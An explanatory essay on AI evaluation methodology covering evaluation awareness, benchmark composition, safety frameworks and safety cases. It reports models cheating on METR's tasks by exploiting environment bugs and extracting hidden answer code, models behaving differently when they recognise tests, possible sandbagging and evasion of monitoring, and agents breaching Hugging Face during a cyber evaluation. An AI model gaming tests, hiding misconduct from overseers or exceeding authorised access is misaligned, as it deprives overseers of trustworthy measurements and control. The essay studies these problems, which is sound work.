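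Whether a model can produce a harmful output at all is a separate question, and reproducing one is much stronger evidence on it than a clean result. If testers reproduce a harmful output and their procedure has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the odds that the model is capable of it rise a hundredfold, whereas a clean result barely changes them.

For red-teaming campaigns, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the chance that a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model and the chance that it would succeed against an acceptable one. If these are 90 and 10 percent, to use an invented example, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts for a harm with a rate of 0.1 percent. But if the team would also break 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third,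 so a high success rate for attacks doesn't prove that a test is good.

To estimate the first of these chances, testers need a positive control, a model that they know has the fault. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol serves roughly as a positive control. If Astra were as prone as Sol to exceed its authorised target, it would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of completing ten independent cases without doing so. Even a small test could therefore show that Astra behaves better than Sol in these situations. The evidence about real use is weaker, particularly if Astra can tell that the situations are tests.

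### When a model recognises a test

Recent models can often tell records of tests from records of real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors.

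This measures recognition when models are asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly and the question didn't distort their answers. Models may also be recognising what a benchmark looks like. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which varied format and context separately, the best open model scored only 0.622. Tests that look more like ordinary work might therefore be harder to recognise.

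A model that recognises a test may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real. On a capability test, it may underperform on purpose or use what it knows about the test to cheat. A verified success remains valid, but a clean result becomes much harder to interpret. Suppose a model recognises four tests in five, always behaves well when it does, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only about 60 of 300 clean trials are informative, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in real use rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. If the model recognises every test, more trials add no information about real use.

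Testers can't solve the problem of evaluation awareness by discarding the trials in which a model mentions being in a test, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that all six open models it studied had internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the internal and written signals barely correlated. Anthropic likewise says that Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness are "significant, and not always verbalized". The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

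Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, compared how often a model refuses harmful requests when it does and doesn't mention being tested. They ran an open model, Qwen3-32B, hundreds of times on each of 55 requests. It refused 34.7 percent of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6 percent when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8 percent when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. The most blatant requests may have prompted both the suspicion and the refusals, so the suspicion may not have caused the refusals. Weighting every request equally reduces the gap between the first and last figures from 45 points to 35. The figures also aren't typical, because Zhuang and Aranguri picked the requests that produced the most awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi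 and colleagues, 2026) finds that a model's written remark about a test has little effect by itself on whether the model refuses.

All this makes recognition a serious reason to doubt clean results, though nobody has a reliable figure for how far it inflates them.

### Three time horizons from one set of runs

A model's conduct during a test can also complicate its capability score. In June 2026, the research group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. The suite has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

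Sol often cheated. By cheating, METR (2026) means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The estimate depends on what happens to those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
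|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the evaluator leaves out the tasks it cheated on, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Under the first rule, the model completes fewer than half the tasks, so its time horizon is shorter than these tasks. Under the other two, the horizon is longer, and the evaluator has to extrapolate to longer tasks, which the suite may not include.

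The rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows an employer how much work the model would finish without cheating, provided that METR caught all the cheating. This may underestimate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the cheating attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, and in Sol's case it left no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the scoring program by any means, which is of some interest to a security team but is a poor measure of software engineering. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

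The same runs are also evidence about the model's conduct. None of the three time horizons measures conduct, so a reader needs the share of attempts in which the model cheated. Detected cheating sets a lower bound on misconduct under the test conditions, just as an honest success sets a lower bound on ability. METR warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the cheating rate, which may therefore not carry over to other work.

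METR also claimed that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because it didn't trust the time horizons. It said its testing focused on capability rather than alignment because it thinks limited capability currently does more than alignment to reduce the risk of losing control of a model.

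Sol's visible misconduct even reassured METR somewhat. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and OpenAI had shared them, which suggests that it would notice worse tendencies too. If future models show far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to evade detection. In Kaur's terms, a clean result would then be likely from both a safe model and a deceptive one, so it would hardly shift the odds. METR says that ruling out such evasion takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

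### Can one standard cover both kinds of claim?

Both kinds of claim can be judged by how much more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a verified success, that depends mostly on the chance of a scoring error or a shortcut. For a clean test, it depends on how many independent trials there were, how well they represent real use, and how often the test would have exposed the fault if it were there. Claims of absence can be supported this way, since three hundred good trials without a failure are real evidence against a failure rate of 5 percent.

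A common pass mark would make less sense. Releasing a chatbot that might help with a weapon requires far more evidence than releasing one that is sometimes rude, even if both tests are clean. Sometimes nobody can calculate how strong the evidence is, either. If a model can detect tests, a positive control that can't will make the test look more sensitive than it is. Running more prompts won't fix that, so the developer needs other kinds of evidence, such as monitoring of real use, which it might combine with test results in a safety case.

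Capability tests should be held to as strict a standard as safety tests. METR's claim that Sol can't fully automate AI research is a claim about capability, but it could be wrong for the same reasons as a claim that a model won't cheat. The testers may have tried the wrong tasks, tried too few, or failed to bring out what the model can do.

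## When results from separate studies can be joined into one argument

A law firm that wants to use an AI system might find two good studies, one of the model's legal knowledge and one of how well lawyers correct its drafts. Both can be right without telling the firm how good the corrected drafts will be. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the problem with what he calls a non-composition principle:

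Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Two inferences can be joined into a longer one that makes the first step and then the second. Even if the evidence for each step is good enough for some stated use, the evidence for the two together may not be.

People who argue from benchmarks often take a model's high score as a sign of general reasoning. They then expect a product built on the model to do professional work, expect human reviewers to improve that work, and approve the product. The score records only the benchmark answers, which are the first of four things Reynolds distinguishes in this argument. The others are the product's output, the output after review, and the consequences of using it.

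### Five fields to match

Two inferences can be joined only if the conclusion of the first is the starting point of the second. To check this, Reynolds describes both with the same five fields.

| Field | What it records | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The system or workflow under test | One study tests a model by itself, the other a product that adds a legal database |
| Population | The rule for which cases count | One uses short, self-contained questions, the other open-ended requests on disputed points of law |
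| Conditions | Prompts, tools, settings and instructions | Reviewers in the two studies have different instructions |
| Outcome | What the study counts | One counts right answers, the other counts memos with a defect |
| Period | The dates and versions that the claim covers | One tested last year's version, the other covers the next six months |

If a field differs between two studies, joining their results requires separate evidence about the effect of that difference. Putting the outcomes on the same scale isn't enough. A change of 0.1 in benchmark accuracy doesn't mean the same as a change of 0.1 in the chance of a defective memo, even though both scales run from 0 to 1.

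Broad terms make mismatches easy to overlook. A benchmark and a firm's work can both consist of "legal tasks" without including the same tasks. "Legal reasoning" has the same problem. Even if researchers used a nomological network to establish that a model reasons well, the firm would still need to know whether the finished product finds the right cases and whether lawyers notice its mistakes.

### A defect in one memo out of five

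Reynolds's main example of results that can't be joined comes from two legal studies. In the first, a model answers 90 percent of a benchmark's legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. In the second, lawyers check drafts from an application that searches for its own sources, and they catch 99 percent of the fabricated citations. A firm might combine the two results and conclude that its reviewed memos will nearly always be right.

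Suppose that on 20 percent of requests the application leaves out a controlling case, meaning a decision that the court has to follow. The benchmark can't reveal this because it supplies the texts, and the review study can't because it counts only false citations in the draft. If the lawyers don't search for missing cases themselves, one final memo in five has a serious defect, even though both published figures are correct. The product of 0.90 and 0.99, about 89 percent, is therefore not the chance that a memo is right.

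The firm could have someone list the controlling cases for each request before seeing the application's draft, then count how many the final memo omits. That count would supply the missing evidence about the workflow, though it wouldn't make the benchmark broader.

Something similar has happened with real products. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, or false statements, because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17 percent of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent. Current versions may do better. Magesh and colleagues also found that the companies had advertised these claims without evidence, inferring what a product would write from how it was designed.

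### When every field matches and the chain still fails

Reynolds adds two requirements for studies whose fields match. First, their assumptions must be compatible, including those about what makes an effect larger or smaller. Second, the final conclusion must reflect the uncertainty in each study and any evidence the studies share. Two studies that use the same faulty answer key, for instance, will share its errors.

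The first requirement can fail even in a simple case. Suppose systems A and B draft memos for the same 100 requests, and A has the higher benchmark score. The same lawyers review all the drafts under the same instructions. They catch 5 of the 10 errors in A's drafts and all 30 in B's. The review study reports only that the lawyers caught 35 of 40 errors, or 87.5 percent.

| | System A | System B | Total |
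|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in drafts | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Errors that lawyers catch | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Errors that remain | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remaining errors predicted from the pooled catch rate | 1.25 | 3.75 | 5 |

The pooled rate gives the right total but is wrong about both systems. A firm that relied on it would choose A, expecting A to leave 1.25 errors and B to leave 3.75, when A leaves five and B leaves none.

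Reynolds's formula shows what went wrong. Let S be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft (with or without an error) and Z the state of the memo after review. Then

P(Z | S) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, S) × P(D = d | S)

The sum runs over the possible states of the draft. One study estimates the last term, how often systems with a given score make errors. The review study estimates P(Z | D), how often an error survives review, but the formula needs P(Z | D, S), how often an error survives when it comes from a system with that score. We can safely substitute P(Z | D) if Z is conditionally independent of S given D. This means that once we know whether a draft contains an error, knowing the system's score doesn't help us predict whether the memo contains one after review. That assumption is false here, because half of A's errors survive and none of B's do.

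Reynolds plausibly suggests that the cause might be that high-scoring systems mostly fail by leaving out cases, which reviewers can't detect from the draft, while low-scoring systems invent citations, which any reviewer can check. In the example, five of A's errors could be omissions and all the other errors fabrications. If the lawyers catch every fabrication and no omissions, a study that reported the two catch rates separately would have led to the right prediction for both systems.

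Reynolds accepts that describing the outcome in more detail than "error" would turn this failure into a visible mismatch between the fields. But someone has to suspect that the type of error matters before adding it to the description, and comparing two records that both list "errors in drafts" won't prompt that suspicion.

A later evaluator can correct the mistake without new tests if the original study kept its detailed results. Published averages are often not enough. Reynolds cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared models' scores with and without it. Across 32 comparisons, the overall score typically changed by about 0.7 percentage points, while the average change on individual questions was typically 6.8 points. Gains on some questions had cancelled losses on others. A firm whose documents are full of irrelevant material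 would want to know which questions got worse, which the overall score doesn't show.

### Multiplying the validity of each stage

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a simpler way to assess a chain, for tests of AI agents. Errors can enter such a test through the tasks, through a language model that plays the user, and through the scoring. Caban gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and suggests an upper limit for the whole test:

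V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the three stages lose 30, 20 and 25 percent of the validity, the limit is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 percent.

This formula isn't very reliable. Caban calls it a conceptual model, not a proved theorem, and it assumes that failures at different stages are independent. Suppose the percentages are the shares of test cases that each stage spoils. If all three stages spoil the same cases, 70 percent are still sound, well above the supposed limit. If they spoil entirely different cases, only 25 percent are sound.

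Caban also can't calculate the total for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper, because none has a usable figure for scoring. Three use a fixed rule to mark the answers, so there is no agreement between judges to measure. A fixed rule can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. In Caban's example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" would accept the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" to a question about the capital of France.

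Some of the available figures also come from different sets of tasks. Caban puts the validity of τ-bench's shop-assistant tasks at 0.62 because an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the benchmark's airline tasks. The figure for simulated users comes from the shop-assistant tasks themselves. Multiplying the two would combine results from different populations, the kind of mismatch that Reynolds's fields are meant to expose. Caban is probably right that several moderate flaws can badly damage a test, but estimating the damage requires following the same cases through every stage.

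### Composition, convergence and replacement

Studies can support one another without forming a chain. Reynolds distinguishes three relations.

Results from separate studies can be joined by composition, where one study's conclusion is a premise of the next. For example, a firm could have several AI systems draft responses to the same requests and find that the systems with higher benchmark scores make fewer errors. A second study could then start from those drafts and measure how many errors remain after review.

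Separate results converge when they support the same claim and none depends on another's conclusion. A benchmark, an expert's assessment and an experiment on a model's internal workings might all suggest that the model reasons. Their agreement strengthens that claim but doesn't automatically broaden it. In a study Reynolds cites, Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires written for people. Models' scores for sexism and racism were correlated (0.47), as the theory behind the questionnaires predicts. But the models' ranking by questionnaire score didn't match their ranking by behaviour on corresponding practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

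In replacement, direct evidence from where the system is used makes the benchmark unnecessary for the decision. If a firm tests an application on its own requests and the final memos are good, it can approve that use without settling whether the underlying model is good at law in general.

People may describe any of these as a benchmark "plus local validation". One can recognise composition by asking whether the conclusion would still have support without the benchmark. If it would, the local study hasn't confirmed the benchmark's prediction. A study of one application can't confirm that prediction anyway, even with 400 requests, because the benchmark score is the same for every request and so can't explain which ones go wrong.

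### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs it, published scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both scores came from the semi-private set of games but with different harnesses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

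With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed. It kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting, so the fairest comparisons are within a row of this table:

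| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The underlying model was the same in both columns, but the object under test was that model with a different kind of memory in each. One could instead record the harness under "conditions". Either way, a claim about one column needs an argument connecting the two before it applies to the other.

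A fixed correction wouldn't make results from the two harnesses comparable, because switching from Standard to the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The harness also changes how much reasoning effort appears to matter. Between low and maximum effort, the score rises from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with Standard but by only 0.6 points with the Provider Adapter, though scores so close to 100 leave little room for improvement.

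TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many news reports, including TNW's own, soon compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra's like-for-like gain was therefore about 55 points, rather than the 92 points in the mismatched comparison.

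The right harness depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to test how well a model does with its maker's own memory features. In July, OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because its models learn to work with retained reasoning and its products use it, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests a setup OpenAI's customers don't normally use. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

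OpenAI benefits from tests that suit the models it sells, but it has a point about prediction, because a customer who will use a model with its memory features learns more from a test that includes them. Comparing models from different companies is harder. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* presents Sol's 38.3 percent as a win over the 30.2 percent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the two scores came from different sets of games as well as different harnesses. Opus 5 got its score on the semi-private games, where Sol's official score was 7.8 percent, compared with 13.3 percent on the games used for its 38.3 percent result.

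François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them and their cost. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. An earlier experiment, which The Decoder also reported, illustrates why. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a known game environment and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

Neither of Astra's scores establishes how it would perform in an office. ARC Prize warns that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

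### Testing in the place of use

A buyer can avoid many of these joins by testing the actual system on the work it will do. Reynolds describes an imaginary employment-law group in Ontario that wants memos on whether a dismissal clause is enforceable and memos on how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The group fixes the version of the application, its database and the instructions to reviewers. It then selects 200 past requests of each kind, all from different clients and none used in development.

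Before any draft exists, two lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for each request, then settle their disagreements. Markers count the defects in each draft, other lawyers review the drafts, and a different set of markers counts the defects that remain. The group approves a use only if it has 95 percent confidence that fewer than 3 percent of final memos are defective. It also rejects a use if any final memo contains a citation that doesn't lead to any source. In one version of the test, the group adds irrelevant cases near the top of the search results.

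| Type of request | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported: the rate is probably below 2.35% |
| Dismissal clause, with irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved: the rate could be as high as 3.11% |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected: the rate is probably above 5.9%, and two citations lead nowhere |

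Reynolds invented these results, so they aren't evidence about any product, but they show why having a lawyer check everything may protect some kinds of drafts better than others. With ordinary search results, review fixed 37 of 38 defective drafts about dismissal clauses (97 percent), but only 34 of 52 about notice periods (65 percent).

The direct test supports using the application for dismissal clauses, with this version of the model and this review procedure. It doesn't show how well the application would work in another office or with the next version of the model, or whether benchmark scores predict defects. The benchmark may still be useful for deciding which products to test.

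Direct testing is most attractive when mistakes are common enough to count and someone can catch them before they do damage. The group could run the application alongside its ordinary work without sending the memos to anyone. Direct testing is a poor way to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because the harm is rare and nobody can responsibly wait for it to happen. Reynolds says that using a dangerous system to learn whether it is safe only shifts the consequences of the uncertainty onto the people it might harm. For such risks, evaluators still have to argue from artificial tests to real use, perhaps in a safety case, and justify each link in that argument.

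### Does the audit add anything to Kane?

One could object that Reynolds has only restated Kane's method, which already requires an evaluator to set out every step from score to conclusion and defend the assumptions behind each one. A complete argument of that kind would include the assumptions needed to join two studies.

Reynolds largely agrees. He says his principle doesn't fill a gap in Kane's theory, and he offers the five fields as a way to apply it to evidence from people who never planned to work together. Kane warns that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and Reynolds replies that this assumes the links are connected. In the legal example, both links are strong but they aren't connected.

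This is a reasonable defence of a practical tool, but the tool's value depends on whether it helps people catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. Reynolds hasn't tested that, and he recommends studies that compare evaluators' decisions with and without the audit. The coverage of Astra suggests there are such mistakes, since writing down the harness beside each score would have exposed the faulty comparison. The example of systems A and B is less encouraging because its fields match, so finding the problem takes someone who knows enough about legal errors to ask whether reviewers catch some kinds more easily than others.

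### Is full matching practical?

Reynolds allows results to be joined when a field differs, if there is good evidence that the difference is harmless for the claim in question. He would ask for less evidence when mistakes have minor consequences. If every field had to be identical, almost no results could be joined. Even the period would rarely match, because a decision about using a system concerns the future, while the evidence comes from the past.

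When a model is updated, a firm needs to test the new build's output, but it can often keep its task definitions, marking rules and lists of authorities. Software could also do much of the work of filling in the fields and comparing them.

The Ontario design is still expensive. Running 400 requests with and without the irrelevant cases produces 800 drafts for lawyers to review, and the authorities must also be listed. For a firm that can't afford this, Reynolds suggests a smaller check of closed cases, a trial alongside normal work and a log of incidents, in return for permission to use the system more narrowly. That seems sensible, because a firm that wants to use one product for every kind of legal question is making a much bigger claim than one that wants help with dismissal clauses, and should expect to pay for more evidence.

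Deciding which differences matter is the harder problem. Reynolds admits that no audit can guarantee a complete list, and that people can rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes. Stating the claim and the pass mark before the test makes such narrowing more difficult. Some information may also be unavailable. If a company changes the model behind a product without telling its customers, a law firm can't know whether it is still using the system it tested. Unless the company lets the firm keep a fixed version or tells it what has changed, the firm has to limit what it approves. If versions change faster than the firm can test them, it may have to give up the use altogether.

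## How evaluation programmes are organised, and how they can start from claims

A law firm that tests a product using its own requests decides what it wants to approve before it chooses any tests. Large evaluation programmes mostly start from something else, such as a list of tasks to cover or a level of ability that would call for new safeguards. Public bodies often start from a legal duty or a wish to compare methods. Someone could use the results of any of these programmes in an argument about a system, but the programmes tend not to explain how the results support a conclusion.

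### HELM: a grid to fill

Before a team at Stanford University built HELM, developers tested their models on different selections of tasks, which made many comparisons impossible. The average model had results on only 17.9 percent of what became HELM's core scenarios. The team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised that average to 96 percent.

The 2022 design is a grid of 16 core scenarios, such as summarising a news article, and seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team could fill 98 of the 112 cells. The empty cells are also useful, because readers can see what the team did not measure.

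A filled cell supports a narrow claim, for example that model A summarised news more accurately than model B with the same prompts. It's much less clear what a whole row supports. HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. A school can't use such a ranking to decide whether a chatbot that gives toxic answers 2 percent of the time is acceptable.

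Definitions also spread from one suite to another. HELM's toxicity scores came from Perspective API, a service that rates text automatically. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how this service, despite its known biases, became the accepted standard for toxicity through a popular benchmark and the larger suites that included that benchmark. The service is due to close soon, so suites that rely on it will need another way to decide what is toxic.

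HELM has since become a family of leaderboards. HELM Capabilities, which started in 2025, replaced win rates with an average score across five scenarios, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' results. MedHELM covers medical work and sorts its tasks into categories that clinicians helped to check. This makes the scores more relevant to a hospital's decision, but the hospital still has to argue that its notes, patients and staff are similar enough to those in the tests.

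### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

The big AI companies organise their safety testing around decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

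GPT-6 Astra is an example of how the thresholds work in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that the company could not rule out Critical capability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September, the company had run more tests and decided that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, meeting the threshold means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems and work out how to attack them without anyone directing it.

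Acting on "cannot rule out" is sensible, because waiting for proof would leave a dangerous model without safeguards. But the framework doesn't settle which results would show that a model has crossed the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations. Suppose a model breaks into six of ten well-protected test systems. Two experts could accept that result and still disagree about whether six is "many", or whether the test systems are as well protected as a bank's. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges such questions and makes recommendations.

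A second gap comes after the threshold, because the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and the company also needs an argument that they do. OpenAI is now revising the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The breach happened in July, when OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. A release threshold would not have prevented it, since the agents did the damage during testing.

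Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has become less mechanical. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in the newsletter thezvi, identifies flexibility as the fundamental design principle of the 2026 version. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model to assess potentially dangerous capabilities, and plans a broader risk report every three to six months.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues partly by comparison. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk. It found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new concerning alignment properties. This is an efficient way to assess a new model, but it rests on three assumptions: that the judgement about Fable 5 was right, that people will use Opus 5 in similar ways, and that no single dangerous ability has grown even though overall capability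 has not.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate unnoticed if a company compares each model only with the one before. If its tests can't detect a 10 percent rise, the risk could be 61 percent higher after five models (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61) without any comparison showing an increase. Occasionally comparing new models with a fixed baseline would reveal this.

### What public bodies ask for

The UK AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models, sometimes before release, and gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. Its results mostly support claims about what a model could do under the institute's test conditions. The institute isn't a regulator, so the company decides what to do about the results.

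The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary risk framework in 2023. An organisation that follows it first maps where and how people will use a system, then measures the system and records how far the results generalise. That order is close to starting from a claim. But NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so two companies could follow the framework, get the same result and make opposite decisions.

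The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a complete argument. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to explain why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, what safety margin they allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. They also define their own levels of risk, so a regulator can see whether a company kept to its standard but needs some other reason to think the standard is high enough.

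An international network of government institutes, which first met in November 2024, has run joint exercises in which several members test the same model. These exercises can show whether institutes get the same result with the same method. Agreement would be good evidence that the method is reliable, but the institutes could all be measuring the wrong thing.

### Working back from a conclusion

Designers can avoid these gaps by writing down the conclusion first. Educational testing has a well-developed version of this approach, called evidence-centred design. Robert Mislevy and colleagues worked it out at the Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation. The designer decides what to claim about a student, then what behaviour would be evidence for the claim, and then what tasks would let the student show that behaviour.

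For example, the claim might be that a student can plan an experiment. Good evidence would be that she changes one factor at a time and holds the others steady. A multiple-choice question about the meaning of "control group" would be a poor task, because she could answer it from memory. A better task would give her seeds, lamps and fertiliser and ask her to find out what makes plants grow faster.

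Safety cases apply similar reasoning to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three-part format. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "this model cannot do X". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Benchmark reports often include the evidence and imply the claim, but leave out the argument.

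Lee and colleagues sort arguments into types, including demonstrative, comparative and risk-based. In their terms, Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5 is partly comparative. They warn that comparative arguments are weaker in AI than in traditional engineering, because the baseline is often a system that nobody formally certified.

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers know the system's boundaries and design it to a specification. Lee and colleagues explain why the method needs changes for AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare results with. A supplier may also change its model without notice, so a company that builds on the model can't keep the system as it was when assessed. Whoever writes a safety case for AI therefore has to state when it expires.

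### A safety case under outside review

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Their claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, an AI would need both expert skill at acting unnoticed and a basic understanding of its own situation.
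2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined how well DeepMind had defined and supported the premises. Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months, with little contact with DeepMind.

Many of their criticisms concern the top claim. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" or specify whether the system was only the model or also included its tools, memory and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Those deployments carry very different risks, so a reviewer can't tell how strong the evidence needs to be.

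The first premise also lacked support. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight could do such harm only if it matched the most skilled humans at going unnoticed. The reviewers offer two accidents as counter-examples. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Both involved privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls, but no concealment.

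The strength of these counter-examples depends on the missing definition of "severe", and the dispute about the premise can't be settled until both sides agree on one. Barrett and colleagues define a single incident as severe if it causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's losses meet that threshold, but Knight Capital's don't. In other work, DeepMind described severe harms as ones that significantly harm humanity, which might exclude both accidents.

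For the second premise, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model didn't reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks. The safety case depends on the broader claim that the model didn't have those abilities to a degree that would matter in deployment, and they found only weak support for that. They decided not to publish numbers because the likelihoods would be highly subjective and the tests overlap.

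The case also had open defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if correct. DeepMind had listed some of these but hadn't estimated the risk they left or explained why it was acceptable. Finally, the case needed to include the conditions under which it would no longer be valid. The argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of those abilities because they make products more useful.

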